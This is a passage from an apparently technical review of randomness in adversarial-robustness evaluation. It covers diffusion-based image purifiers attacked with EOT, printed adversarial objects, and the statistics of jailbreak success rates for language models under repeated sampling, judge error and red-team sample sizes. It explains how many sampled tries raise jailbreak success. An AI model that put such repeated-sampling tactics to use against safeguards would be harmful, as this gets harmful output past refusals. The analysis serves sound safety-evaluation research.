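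| Starting noise | Removal noise | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Unknown | 47.3% |
| Known | Unknown | 45.4% |
| Unknown | Known | 35.3% |
| Known | Known | 16.8% |

The clairvoyant attacker in the last row, which has complete knowledge of the noise, had a success rate 30.5 percentage points higher than the noise-blind attacker in the first row.

Robust accuracy fell by 1.9 points (19 pictures, which could be chance) when the attacker knew only the starting noise, and by 12.0 points when the attacker knew only the removal noise. These drops total 13.9 points, less than half the drop when the attacker knew both, so either part of the noise gives considerable protection while it remains unknown.

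A second purifier, used as a control, adds starting noise in the same way but no removal noise, so an attacker who knows the starting noise knows all the noise. Such an attacker defeated this purifier almost completely. This suggests that much of the protection comes from the attacker not knowing the noise, because starting noise that worked simply by washing out adversarial changes would still protect pictures when the attacker knew its values.

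The gap of 30.5 points is an imperfect measure of the value of foresight, because a better noise-blind attack may have been available. With 200 steps and 20 samples, Liu and colleagues lowered the purifier's robust accuracy from 47.3 to 41.0 per cent, which closes about a fifth of the gap. More computation might also have improved the clairvoyant attack, so the value of foresight could be smaller or larger than the gap in the table.

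Researchers disagree about whether protection that depends on unknown noise should count as robustness. Liu and Wei call the accuracy that remains under known noise "bona fide" robustness. They attribute the extra accuracy under unknown noise to gradient masking, where a defence hides useful gradients without removing the underlying weakness. Liu and colleagues treat the noise as a real source of robustness that designers could strengthen. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* accepts randomness chosen afresh for each input as a legitimate secret, but not a single fixed random vector that an attacker could work out from the system's answers. On that view, the known-noise figure is right for a classifier with a fixed seed and the noise-blind figure for one that draws new noise each time. The noise-blind figure still requires a strong attack, since a better one might close part of the gap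 between the two figures.

### Why the average gradient misses the best direction

Liu and Wei compared how much a purified picture varies when the noise changes with how much it varies when the input changes slightly. Changing the noise produced about 170 times as much variance. Two noise draws can therefore turn the same picture into noticeably different purified versions, each with its own weak points.

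A simplified calculation shows what this does to EOT. Suppose that the gradient for each noise draw is an arrow of length 1, and that any two arrows have cosine similarity $\rho$, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average of $m$ arrows has length $\sqrt{(1+(m-1)\rho)/m}$. Its dot product with the gradient of a new draw is $\rho$ on average, so their cosine similarity is about

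$$\frac{\rho\sqrt m}{\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}}\;\longrightarrow\;\sqrt\rho \quad\text{as } m\to\infty .$$

Taking more samples brings the average closer to the best direction for the actual draw, but only up to a limit. Liu and Wei built attacks for two separate noise draws and measured a similarity of 0.08 between the resulting changes. With $\rho=0.08$, the formula gives 0.20 for ten samples and never more than 0.29. They also measured a similarity of 0.17 between an EOT attack and the known-noise attack. For a small step, the increase in loss is proportional to this similarity, so even a perfectly estimated average gradient would raise the loss by less than a third as much as an attacker who knows the noise could.

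The formula is a rough guide because real attacks take many steps and use only the sign of each gradient component. It agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that extra EOT samples made the attack more similar to the known-noise attack and lowered robust accuracy, with diminishing returns in both. The formula also shows that similarity can be low even when the attacker estimates the gradient well. EOT searches for the change that works best on average, and when noise draws have different weak points, that change differs from the best one for any particular draw.

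Liu and Wei describe EOT as a transfer attack, meaning one that the attacker builds against one system and uses on another. The attacker optimises against the average of many purifiers but faces a single one. Liu and Wei suggest that many more samples might produce a much more similar and more successful attack. If the formula is roughly right, that attack would still be much less successful than the clairvoyant's.

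This leaves open whether some change to a picture would fool the classifier on nearly every draw. Liu and colleagues tested this by restricting the noise to 128 possible draws, all known to the attacker. They changed each picture in one step along the average of the 128 gradients, and the loss rose much less than when they used the gradient of the exact draw. They conclude that no single direction works for all noise. The test doesn't fully support this conclusion, because it used one-step changes to 128 pictures, and many small steps may find a change that one step misses.

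*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports contrary evidence. Its attack makes smooth changes that extend over many neighbouring pixels, and it reduced robust accuracy to about zero even when the classifier took a majority vote over several purified copies. An attack can defeat such a vote only if it works on most draws. However, the paper contrasts these changes with attacks that have a strict size limit, so the result does not show that a change within the usual limit of 8/255 can work on most draws.

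Adding more noise is another way to test its effect. When Liu and colleagues added an extra source of randomness to DiffPure's noise-removal steps, robust accuracy rose from 56.0 to 59.8 per cent, and accuracy without an attack fell from 89.3 to 85.3 per cent. More noise also makes the average gradient harder to estimate, so an attacker might recover some of the 3.8 points by taking more samples. Comparing defences with different amounts of noise is fair only if the attack is close to its best against each.

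### A conflicting result with fixed seeds

Lucas and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite about DiffPure, that most of its robustness comes from removing noise and not from randomness. They compared it with their fixed-seed version, which uses the same noise when the attack is optimised and when it is scored. Robust accuracy was 88 per cent with random noise and 67 per cent with fixed noise. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83 per cent, and using three matched the fully random version.

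| Experiment | Noise unknown | Noise known or fixed | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas and colleagues, DiffPure | 88% | 67% | 76% |
| Liu and colleagues, similar purifier, with EOT | 47.3% | 16.8% | 36% |
| Liu and Wei, similar purifier, with EOT | 59.3% | 23.7% | 40% |
| Liu and Wei, similar purifier, without EOT | 71.9% | 23.7% | 33% |

All three studies found that fixed or known noise helps the attacker. Their estimates of the remaining robustness differ, probably mainly because the attack in the earliest study was weak. Other studies put DiffPure's accuracy without any attack at 89 to 90 per cent, so an attack that leaves it at 88 per cent has hardly worked. Nie and colleagues had themselves reported a lower robust accuracy of 70.6 per cent.

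Inaccurate gradients could explain much of this weakness. Computing an exact gradient through all the removal steps takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues used the *adjoint method*, which saves memory by solving a second equation to recover the gradient. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, point out that its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. They replaced the adjoint method with a *surrogate*, a purifier with fewer and larger removal steps, and computed the gradient through it directly.

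DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.4 per cent with adjoint gradients and 46.8 per cent with surrogate gradients, both with 200 steps and 20 EOT samples. The 27.5-point difference comes from the gradient computation alone. A coarser surrogate gave 50.1 per cent and a very coarse one 62.9 per cent, so the result also depends on how coarse the surrogate is. Lee and Kim could compute the full gradient exactly for a version of DiffPure without removal noise, and using it lowered robust accuracy from 70.5 to 36.0 per cent.

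Lucas and colleagues used DiffPure's published code and its existing version of PGD, so they probably used adjoint gradients too, although they do not name the method. Poor gradients are unlikely to explain the whole difference in the random case, since Lee and Kim's adjoint attack still reduced robust accuracy to 74 per cent. Too few steps or samples could explain the rest. In the fixed case, every sample has the same noise, so the number of samples cannot explain the difference between 67 per cent and the 17 to 24 per cent in the other two studies. Something else must explain it, such as the gradients, the number of steps or the purifiers themselves.

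It is also unclear which noise Lucas and colleagues fixed. They describe the starting noise as DiffPure's only random component, whereas Liu and colleagues describe new noise at every removal step. If resetting the seed fixed only the starting noise, the 67 per cent should be compared with Liu and colleagues' 45.4 per cent, not their 16.8 per cent. The 21-point drop that Lucas and colleagues found is much larger than the 1.9-point drop that Liu and colleagues found when fixing the starting noise alone. This suggests that the reset fixed more than the starting noise, but the two attacks differ too much to be sure.

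The result for two alternating noise patterns also suggests that the attack was weak. In the simplified calculation, the average of two gradients with $\rho=0.08$ has a similarity of 0.74 with each of them. An attacker who knew both patterns and averaged over them should therefore have lost only part of the advantage they had against a single pattern. In the experiment, however, adding the second pattern raised robust accuracy by 16 points, out of a 21-point difference between fixed and random noise.

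Newer work supports the explanation based on gradients. *ADBM* (2024) describes the adjoint evaluation as flawed and the first attempts to correct it as insufficient. Kassis and colleagues list further errors in earlier code, such as too few EOT samples and rounding that makes the time steps differ between the purification and the gradient computation. Their own software runs the samples in parallel and can use up to 128. The estimates of DiffPure's robust accuracy with improved gradients that Liu and Wei report are close together: 46.8 per cent from Lee and Kim, 48.9 per cent from Liu and colleagues and 45.8 per cent from *ADBM*. This agreement does not prove that the three attacks are optimal, because they are similar to each other. Kassis and colleagues report that AutoAttack with corrected gradients does significantly better than earlier attacks, even when they score each image on a single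 purification.

The evidence therefore supports the larger estimates of the protection that a purifier gets from unknown noise. Repeating the alternating-seed experiment on DiffPure itself, with corrected gradients and all the noise controlled, would settle the question more directly.

Part of the earlier conclusion still holds. Liu and colleagues' classifier had a robust accuracy of zero without purification, so the 16.8 per cent that remains under known noise is a real effect of the purifier. Liu and Wei attribute this effect to compression. With the noise fixed, their purifier shrank small differences between pictures to about 23 per cent of their original size, which leaves many adversarial changes too small to alter the label. They used this measurement and the unprotected classifier's sensitivity to predict a robust accuracy of 26 to 28 per cent, close to the measured 23.7 per cent.

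The conclusion is also more convincing for the other two defences that Lucas and colleagues studied. For *randomised smoothing*, the majority vote over noisy copies, the random and fixed versions had almost the same robust accuracy once the vote included about five copies, and the defence normally uses 100. A vote over many copies averages out most of the noise, so knowing the noise in advance helps an attacker little. DiffPure, by contrast, normally purifies a picture only once, so the noise can decide the answer. The remaining defence, which removes noise with an energy-based model, was about equally robust with random and fixed noise even when it processed a single copy. How much foresight helps an attacker therefore depends on how strongly the noise affects the final answer.

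### Submitting the same picture again

Fresh noise also has a disadvantage for the defender, because an attacker can submit the same picture repeatedly until the classifier makes a mistake. This attacker needs no gradients or other knowledge of the system beyond its answers. As before, a classifier that is right with probability $p$ on each independent try is right on all $N$ tries with probability $p^N$.

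Lucas and colleagues tested this on randomised smoothing. They had a classifier label 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, then divided the labels into groups of $n$ to simulate many separate votes. From these votes they estimated $p$ for each image and calculated $p^N$. The randomised version became less robust than the fixed-seed one as the number of tries grew, at every vote size they tested, including the usual 100 copies.

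Taking the vote over more noisy copies slows the decline for most pictures but not for the hardest ones. Suppose there are only two classes and the classifier labels 70 per cent of a picture's noisy copies correctly. With one copy per try, it has a 3 per cent chance of being right on all ten tries. With a vote of 101 copies per try, it is almost certainly right on all ten. If it labels only 52 per cent of the copies correctly, the same vote is right about 66 per cent of the time and has a 1.5 per cent chance of being right on all ten tries.

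Some evaluations of purification now include repeated tries. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that a single evaluation underestimates the risk from resubmission. Its test counts an attack on an image as successful if any of $N$ purifications, typically ten, leads to a wrong label. Kassis and colleagues combine a test of this kind with corrected gradients and report robust accuracy below 17.19 per cent. That figure is not directly comparable with the 48.9 per cent from single tries, because both the attack and the definition of success changed.

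The number of tries can be much larger than $N$, because the evaluators in these tests purify the picture $N$ times at every step of the attack. An attack of 100 steps with ten purifications each would give 1,000 chances of an error. If the classifier mislabels a picture 1 per cent of the time without any attack, the picture has a 90 per cent chance of being labelled correctly every time in ten tries, but only a 0.004 per cent chance in 1,000. An evaluation of this kind therefore needs a baseline in which the unaltered picture gets the same number of tries, so that the evaluators don't attribute the classifier's ordinary errors to the attack.

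Scoring each image on a single purification gives an unbiased estimate of average one-try success if the purification uses a fresh random draw, and a thousand images make the estimate fairly precise. Kassis and colleagues call this practice "statistically invalid", which is too strong if the aim is to estimate that average. Their criticism is right about repeated tries, because one draw per image does not show how the success probability varies between images.

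In Liu and colleagues' tests of their purifier, the noise-blind attack succeeded on 52.7 per cent of pictures in one try, and the clairvoyant attack on 83.2 per cent. If every picture had the same 52.7 per cent chance, the noise-blind attack would pass 83.2 per cent within three tries. Repeated tries would gain nothing if the attack always worked on the same 52.7 per cent of pictures and never on the others. Scoring each finished picture on perhaps 20 fresh draws of the noise would show which case is closer.

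Fixing the seed stops attackers from gaining by repeating an attack, but gives them a reason to discover the noise. For this purifier, an attacker who learned the fixed noise could reduce robust accuracy from 47.3 to 16.8 per cent in a single try. Whether a defender should fix the seed depends on whether attackers are more likely to get many attempts or to learn the seed.

### Printed objects

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) introduced EOT as a way to make physical objects that would fool a classifier from many viewpoints. The attack averaged over random transformations that represented physical changes in angle, distance, lighting and the camera. The researchers printed a toy turtle with a surface pattern meant to make the classifier label it a rifle, and a baseball meant to be labelled espresso, and took 100 photographs of each.

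| Object | Intended wrong label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The attack's success rate depends on the attacker's aim. For the baseball, it is 59 per cent if only the intended label counts and 90 per cent if any mistake does. These photographs test the patterns on fresh noise, because Athalye and colleagues had optimised them on simulated views. The photographs also test whether the simulated transformations were realistic enough, which new draws from the same simulation could not do.

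With 100 independent photographs, the standard error would be about 4 percentage points for the turtle and 5 for the baseball. But a photographer chooses viewpoints rather than sampling them from a defined distribution, and photographs taken close together share light and background. The real uncertainty is therefore probably larger, and the percentages apply to the particular mix of viewpoints photographed.

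Comparing two printed objects is harder still, especially outdoors. The light, the shadows and the camera's position may change while the experimenter swaps the objects, so a difference in success may come from the conditions rather than the objects. The experimenter can photograph both objects together or alternate between them quickly, but cannot replay the same noise draw, as is possible in a simulation. Saved photographs let the experimenter compare two classifiers on identical views of one object and repeat any randomness inside the classifiers, but they do not show how a different object would have looked when the picture was taken.

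## Repeated sampling of language models

When a language model samples a response, the random choices it makes are one noise draw. Whether the attack succeeds on that response is the realised result, and the prompt's probability $p$ of succeeding in one try is the expected result. Studies of *jailbreaks*, attacks that try to make a model comply with requests it should refuse, usually report an "attack success rate", which may be based on one response per prompt or on the best of several hundred.

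*The Instability of Safety* measured how often the result changes between runs. It tested four models on 876 harmful requests, with no attack added, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. An automatic judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of requests received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response at temperature 1.0 matched the verdict from many samples 90.3 per cent of the time. Even at temperature 0, labels changed on 5 to 12 per cent of requests, partly because of small numerical differences in the hardware and partly because the judge was inconsistent.

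Even with many samples, an attacker learns less from the verdict than from $p$. If a model complies with a request in four runs out of ten, the majority verdict is a refusal, but an attacker with five tries has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

### One response against the best of 392

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison that Huang and colleagues published in 2023. On a chat version of Llama 2, the Generation Exploitation attack had a success rate of 0.89 and the GCG attack had a success rate of 0.31. For Generation Exploitation, Huang and colleagues drew eight responses at each of 49 sampling settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. They drew one response for GCG.

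The first figure is therefore close to a success rate over 392 tries, while the second is the success rate for a single try. The extra tries could account for the whole difference, since 392 tries raise a single-try success rate of 1 per cent to 98 per cent. A single-try rate of 0.31 is compatible with a 392-try rate anywhere from 0.31 to almost 1, so these two figures cannot show which method is better.

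Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 prompts, drawing 49 responses to each prompt at each of the 49 settings, to separate the effect of the settings from that of extra tries. The success rate for a single try stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered $p$ for many prompts but raised it from almost zero to a small value for others.

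Changes of this kind can leave average one-try success the same and still have a large effect over many tries. Suppose $p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.8 for one prompt and rises from 0 to 0.02 for five others, so the average does not change. Over 49 tries, the first prompt still succeeds almost certainly, and each of the other five now has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the high success rates came from combining more varied output with many tries, not from the settings alone. Their evidence is clearest for the larger of the two chat models they tested. For the smaller one, one-try success also rose noticeably with temperature.

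They then tested how well an attacker could do without a jailbreak. They took 160 prompts from a study by Chu and colleagues, which had compared 17 jailbreak methods using about 50 tries for each but only one try for the unmodified prompts. With 50 responses per prompt at temperature 2.0, 83 per cent of the unmodified prompts succeeded at least once. The best method in the original study had reached 88 per cent, give or take 4 points. The remaining gap is hard to interpret because the two studies used different judges, but most of the other methods had scored below 60 per cent on Llama 2. Tests of jailbreaks therefore need a baseline with an equal number of tries, as repeated tests of image classifiers do.

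Some of these successes may also have been harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts on political activities against the usage policy they were meant to violate. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for only one prompt. It was borderline for seven and plainly allowed for two.

### Why equal averages give different K-try rates

The K-try success of a set of prompts is the average of $1-(1-p)^K$ over the prompts. As $p$ rises, this quantity rises steeply at first and then levels off. For a given average $\bar p$, it is therefore highest when every prompt has the same $p$ and lowest when each prompt either always or never succeeds:

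$$\bar p \;\le\; \text{K-try success} \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^K .$$

The table compares three sets of prompts. In each set, the probability $p$ that a single try succeeds averages 0.2. In the middle row, $p$ follows a Beta(0.25, 1) distribution, so about a third of prompts have $p$ below 0.01 and about a sixth have $p$ above 0.5.

| Success probabilities | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
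|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has $p=0.2$ | 20% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| $p$ varies widely | 20% | 50% | 71% | 84% |
| A fifth have $p=1$, the rest $p=0$ | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The sets also differ in how much a one-try result changes when an evaluator repeats the test. With 100 prompts, the observed success rate has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points in the first set, about 3 in the second and zero in the third.

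Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the slow rise in the middle row. For any one prompt, the chance that all $K$ tries fail shrinks exponentially with $K$. The average over many prompts shrinks much more slowly, because after many tries almost all the remaining failures come from a few very hard prompts. Suppose the density of $p$ across prompts behaves like $C\,p^{\,b-1}$ near zero. For large $K$, only small values of $p$ matter, and $(1-p)^K$ is then close to $e^{-Kp}$. The average failure rate is therefore approximately

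$$\int_0^\infty e^{-Kp}\, C\,p^{\,b-1}\,dp \;=\; C\,\Gamma(b)\,K^{-b},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. In the middle row $b$ is 0.25, so ten times as many tries reduce the failure rate by only about 44 per cent.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in records of repeated attacks on several models with 159 harmful prompts, and of models solving mathematics problems. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Its failure rate fell faster than any power of $K$ because every prompt succeeded within the permitted number of tries, which left no group of very hard prompts to slow the fall in the average.

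Differences in the spread of $p$ can also reverse the ranking of two attacks as the number of tries grows. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared attacks on GPT-4.1-mini using 159 prompts. Text augmentation had a lower success rate than ADV-LLM with one try, but overtook it at 15 tries. At 1,000 tries, its success rate was 92.6 per cent, compared with 75.2 per cent for ADV-LLM. The correct ranking therefore depends on how many tries the attacker has.

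Estimating 1,000-try success from fewer tries is difficult for the same reason. A simple approach is to put each prompt's observed success rate over 100 tries into the formula for K-try success. The resulting estimates are systematically too low, and across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge they missed the measured 1,000-try success by 12.0 percentage points on average. For example, a prompt with $p=0.005$ has a 61 per cent chance of no successes in 100 tries, and the formula then gives it no chance of success at any K. Its real chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is 99.3 per cent.

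Feng and colleagues instead fitted a Beta distribution to the results for all prompts together, which reduced the average error to 1.7 points. They used the shape of the distribution to estimate how many prompts have a very small $p$, because 100 tries are too few to measure such values directly. The method assumes that no prompt has a $p$ of exactly zero, so it predicts that every prompt will eventually succeed.

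An evaluator who draws at least $K$ responses per prompt needs no such assumption. If $s$ of $n$ responses succeed, an unbiased estimate of the prompt's K-try success is

$$1-\binom{n-s}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K},$$

which is the share of all possible sets of $K$ responses that contain a success. With 2 successes in 50 responses, the estimate for ten tries is 36 per cent, whereas the simple approach gives 34 per cent.

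### Judge errors accumulate over tries

All these success rates depend on an automatic judge. Let $t$ be the share of harmful responses that the judge flags and $f$ the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected one-try rate is then

$$m = t\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Two models with the same true success rate can therefore appear to differ. In their example, both models have a true rate of 50 per cent and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on each, but the measured rates are 60 and 46 per cent because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two models.

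If errors are independent across tries, the judge flags at least one of $K$ responses with probability $1-(1-m)^K$. For a model that never complies, $p$ is zero and this becomes $1-(1-f)^K$. A judge that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless responses would report a success on 10 per cent of prompts after ten tries and on 98 per cent after 392. Errors accumulate more slowly if the judge always errs on the same few prompts.

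Judge error could account for some of the success of unmodified prompts at temperature 2.0. With 50 tries, a false-positive rate of 3.5 per cent would produce a measured success rate of 83 per cent even if no response were harmful. There is no evidence that the judge was that inaccurate. But Chouldechova and colleagues reused the judge from Huang and colleagues, who had found that it flagged some responses with no meaningful text as harmful and had to filter these out. An evaluator would need to measure the judge's errors at the temperature being tested, because text becomes less coherent as the temperature rises.

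False positives matter most on hard prompts. The share of flagged responses that are harmful is $tp/m$. With $t=0.9$ and $f=0.01$, this share is 96 per cent for a prompt with $p=0.2$ but only 8 per cent for one with $p=0.001$. Prompts that first "succeed" after hundreds of tries are mostly hard ones, so these late successes are the most likely to be false positives.

Research on other tasks supports this reasoning. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that, on mathematics problems, human experts judged a larger share of accepted answers wrong when it took more tries to get one accepted. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that a checker's false positives limit the accuracy of accepted programs, however many tries a model gets. This limit exists because $tp/m$ does not depend on $K$.

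*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests judges of jailbreaks against 6,642 human labels and finds that they are on average only slightly better than a coin toss. This accuracy does not apply to all responses, because people labelled only those that a first judge had already flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals that are easy to judge. Flagged responses determine K-try success, however, and Best-of-N can make up to 10,000 tries per prompt. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that were truly harmful.

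That correction suits an evaluator who stops at the first flagged response. Several flagged responses to the same prompt are more likely to include at least one that is truly harmful, so *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting more than one. If 30 per cent of flagged responses are truly harmful, the chance that at least one of five is harmful is 83 per cent. But this calculation assumes that the 30 per cent applies to every prompt. For a prompt with $p=0$, all flagged responses are false positives. Having people read the flagged responses avoids the assumption, although it cannot find harmful responses that the judge missed. Agreement between several judges is a poor substitute for human review, because the same study found prompts on which the judges were nearly unanimous and wrong.

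An evaluator who knows $t$ and $f$ can also correct a one-try rate by solving the earlier formula for $p$:

$$p=\frac{m-f}{t-f}.$$

Dividing by $t-f$ magnifies the sampling error. With $t=0.95$, the error grows by a factor of 1.1 if $f$ is 0.05 and by a factor of 5 if $f$ is 0.75. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes the same trade-off in a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. Allowing for judge error kept the chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model below 5 per cent even with a very poor judge, but with such a judge the test often failed to pass safe models. The evaluator has to measure $t$ and $f$ separately for each model and attack, because the model and the attack can both change the style of the responses.

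### What zero successes can establish

An attack that never succeeds in $n$ tries may still have a success probability $p$ above zero. If the tries are independent, the chance of no successes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ of $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this bound to safety tests. Zero harmful responses in 520 trials gives an upper bound of 0.57 per cent, and zero in 2,100 gives 0.14 per cent.

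| True rate of harm | Chance of none in 520 trials | Chance of none in 2,100 trials | Trials needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |

Kaur argues that finding no harmful responses is strong evidence about common harms but weak evidence about rare ones. Zero harmful responses in 520 trials is 13.7 times as likely at a true rate of 0.5 per cent as at 1 per cent, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05 per cent as at 0.1 per cent.

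The bound applies to success on a single try, and an attacker with many tries can succeed much more often. If every prompt had a $p$ of 0.57 per cent, an attacker with 100 tries per prompt would succeed on about 44 per cent of prompts, even though 520 single tries had produced no successes. If the judge misses a fifth of harmful responses, the upper bound rises from 0.57 to 0.72 per cent.

Trials are often not independent. Many test sets contain groups of similar prompts, and a model tends to respond similarly to prompts in the same group. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides $n$ by $1+(g-1)\rho$, where $g$ is the average group size and $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones, which is fewer than the 299 needed for a harm rate of 1 per cent. If an expert makes 100 attempts and adapts each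 to the results of earlier ones, the attempts together form a single trial of an attack policy.

A report should also state whether it counts prompts or responses. Anthropic reported in 2023 that its model Claude 2 gave a harmful response in 4 of 328 cases. Kaur points out that the company had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the number of harmful responses was between 4 and 20, or 0.2 to 1.2 per cent of the total. The published figures do not narrow this range much, though Anthropic noted that in one case about half of the responses were harmful.

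Kaur's audit covers eight test suites with between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven are large enough to meet the 5 per cent standard for a harm rate of 1 per cent, and none is large enough for 0.1 per cent. Comparing two models takes more data, about 3,700 prompts per model to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent with 80 per cent probability. The suites would detect that fall only 15 to 59 per cent of the time. These figures come from the suites' sizes and from assumed rather than measured harm rates. The suites also measure different things. One tests mainly whether models refuse harmless requests, and another consists of multiple-choice questions.

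In a preliminary review of nine safety disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful responses and an exact number of trials. None of the nine reported how strongly the trials depended on one another.

A failed attack is also informative only if it would probably have succeeded on an unsafe model. Suppose an attack succeeds on 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. A failure is then nine times as likely on a safe model as on an unsafe one. If the attack instead succeeds on 85 per cent of safe models, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely on a safe model. Kaur therefore recommends testing the attack on a model known to have the dangerous capability. A high success rate alone does not show that an attack distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones.

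### Whether to rank attacks by K-try success

Feng and colleagues argue that success over many tries is the more realistic measure, because attackers can automate their attempts and may need only one harmful response. For an attacker with $K$ tries, the noise draw is the whole set of $K$ responses, and K-try success is the expected result. One-try success would greatly understate the danger from a prompt that works once in 200 tries.

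One disadvantage of ranking attacks by $K$-try success is that the order can depend on $K$, as it did for text augmentation and ADV-LLM. Another is that differences between attacks disappear when most prompts eventually succeed. Against Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods that Feng and colleagues tested had 1,000-try rates between 97.5 and 100 per cent with one judge. With a stricter judge, the rates ranged from 88 to 99 per cent.

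K-try success also uses the data less efficiently, because it records only whether any try on a prompt succeeded, not how many did. Suppose two attacks have one-try success rates of 2 and 2.5 per cent on every prompt, and an evaluator tries each attack 50 times on each of 100 prompts. The expected difference between the attacks is 1.7 times its standard error for one-try success, but only 1.2 times for 50-try success calculated from the same responses.

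*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect for 11 language models on four sets of competition mathematics problems. On one set, rankings by average one-try success settled after about 27 trials per problem and rankings by K-try success after about 49. On two others, K-try rankings often failed to settle within 80 trials. However, Hariri and colleagues defined the correct ranking as the one given by average success over all 80 trials, so a K-try ranking that truly differed from it would count as unsettled however precisely they measured it. Their results are good evidence that one-try success needs fewer trials to identify the best average performer, but they do not show which attack is more dangerous when an attacker can keep trying.

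An evaluator who draws $n$ responses per prompt and records each result can estimate one-try success and K-try success for every $K$ up to $n$, and so can choose between the measures after collecting the data. If the evaluator publishes the number of successes for each prompt, readers can calculate the success rate for the number of tries they consider realistic, provided that the compared attacks had matching budgets.

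## Studies of shared noise draws and paired tests

Drawing more responses makes the estimate of each attack's success rate more precise, but an evaluator comparing two attacks can often gain more by scoring both on the same noise draws, a technique simulation researchers call *common random numbers*. A lucky draw then usually favours both attacks, so subtracting one cost from the other removes much of the luck.

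### The variance of a difference

Let the realised costs of attacks A and B have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$. If each attack has its own $n$ draws, the difference between their mean realised costs has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{n}.$$

If both attacks face the same $n$ draws, the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two costs on a shared draw. The expected difference is the same in both designs, because sharing changes only how the costs are matched, not the distribution of either one.

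Sharing therefore reduces the variance if $\rho$ is positive, does nothing if $\rho$ is zero and increases the variance if $\rho$ is negative. To benefit from a positive correlation, the evaluator has to analyse the differences $d_i=c_A(w_i)-c_B(w_i)$ draw by draw. The usual *paired t-test* divides their mean by its standard error:

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt n},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. The test has $n-1$ degrees of freedom, compared with $2n-2$ for an ordinary test on separate draws. Pairing thus has a small price when $\rho$ is zero. With five draws, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 20 per cent wider.

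In the one-step example, the target is 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 pushes the output towards or away from it. The best action is 0.909. The table gives the number of draws needed for this action's advantage over another to equal two standard errors.

| Other action | Difference in expected cost | Shared draws | Separate draws per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 0.909 | 4 | 7 |
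| 0.6 | 0.105 | 35 | 152 |
| 0.809 | 0.011 | 331 | 9,743 |
| 0.859 | 0.003 | 1,323 | about 147,000 |

For the action 0.6, the two costs have variances of 0.133 and 0.285 and a correlation of 0.83. Each difference between them has a variance of 0.418 with separate draws and 0.096 with shared draws. If there are just enough draws for the true difference to equal two standard errors, a test at the 5 per cent level would miss it about half the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time takes about twice as many draws, whether they are separate or shared.

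The advantage of sharing noise draws grows as the attacks become more alike. If the actions differ by $\delta$, their expected costs differ in proportion to $\delta^2$. The standard deviation of a paired difference shrinks in proportion to $\delta$, but with separate draws it hardly shrinks. The number of draws needed therefore grows as $1/\delta^2$ with sharing and as $1/\delta^4$ without it. Sharing also makes the t-test more accurate here, because the $w^2$ term that gives each cost a long right tail cancels in the paired difference, leaving it exactly normal.

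Sharing noise draws makes a comparison less precise when noise that helps one attack hurts the other. Suppose one attack stops short of the target with an action of 0.5 and another overshoots with 1.5. Under shared noise, their costs have a correlation of −1/3, and the variance of the difference is 1.00, compared with 0.75 under independent draws. In this symmetrical case, the evaluator could instead give one attack the noise $w$ and the other $-w$. The difference would then be 0.20 on every pair, with zero variance.

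### When shared draws are guaranteed to help

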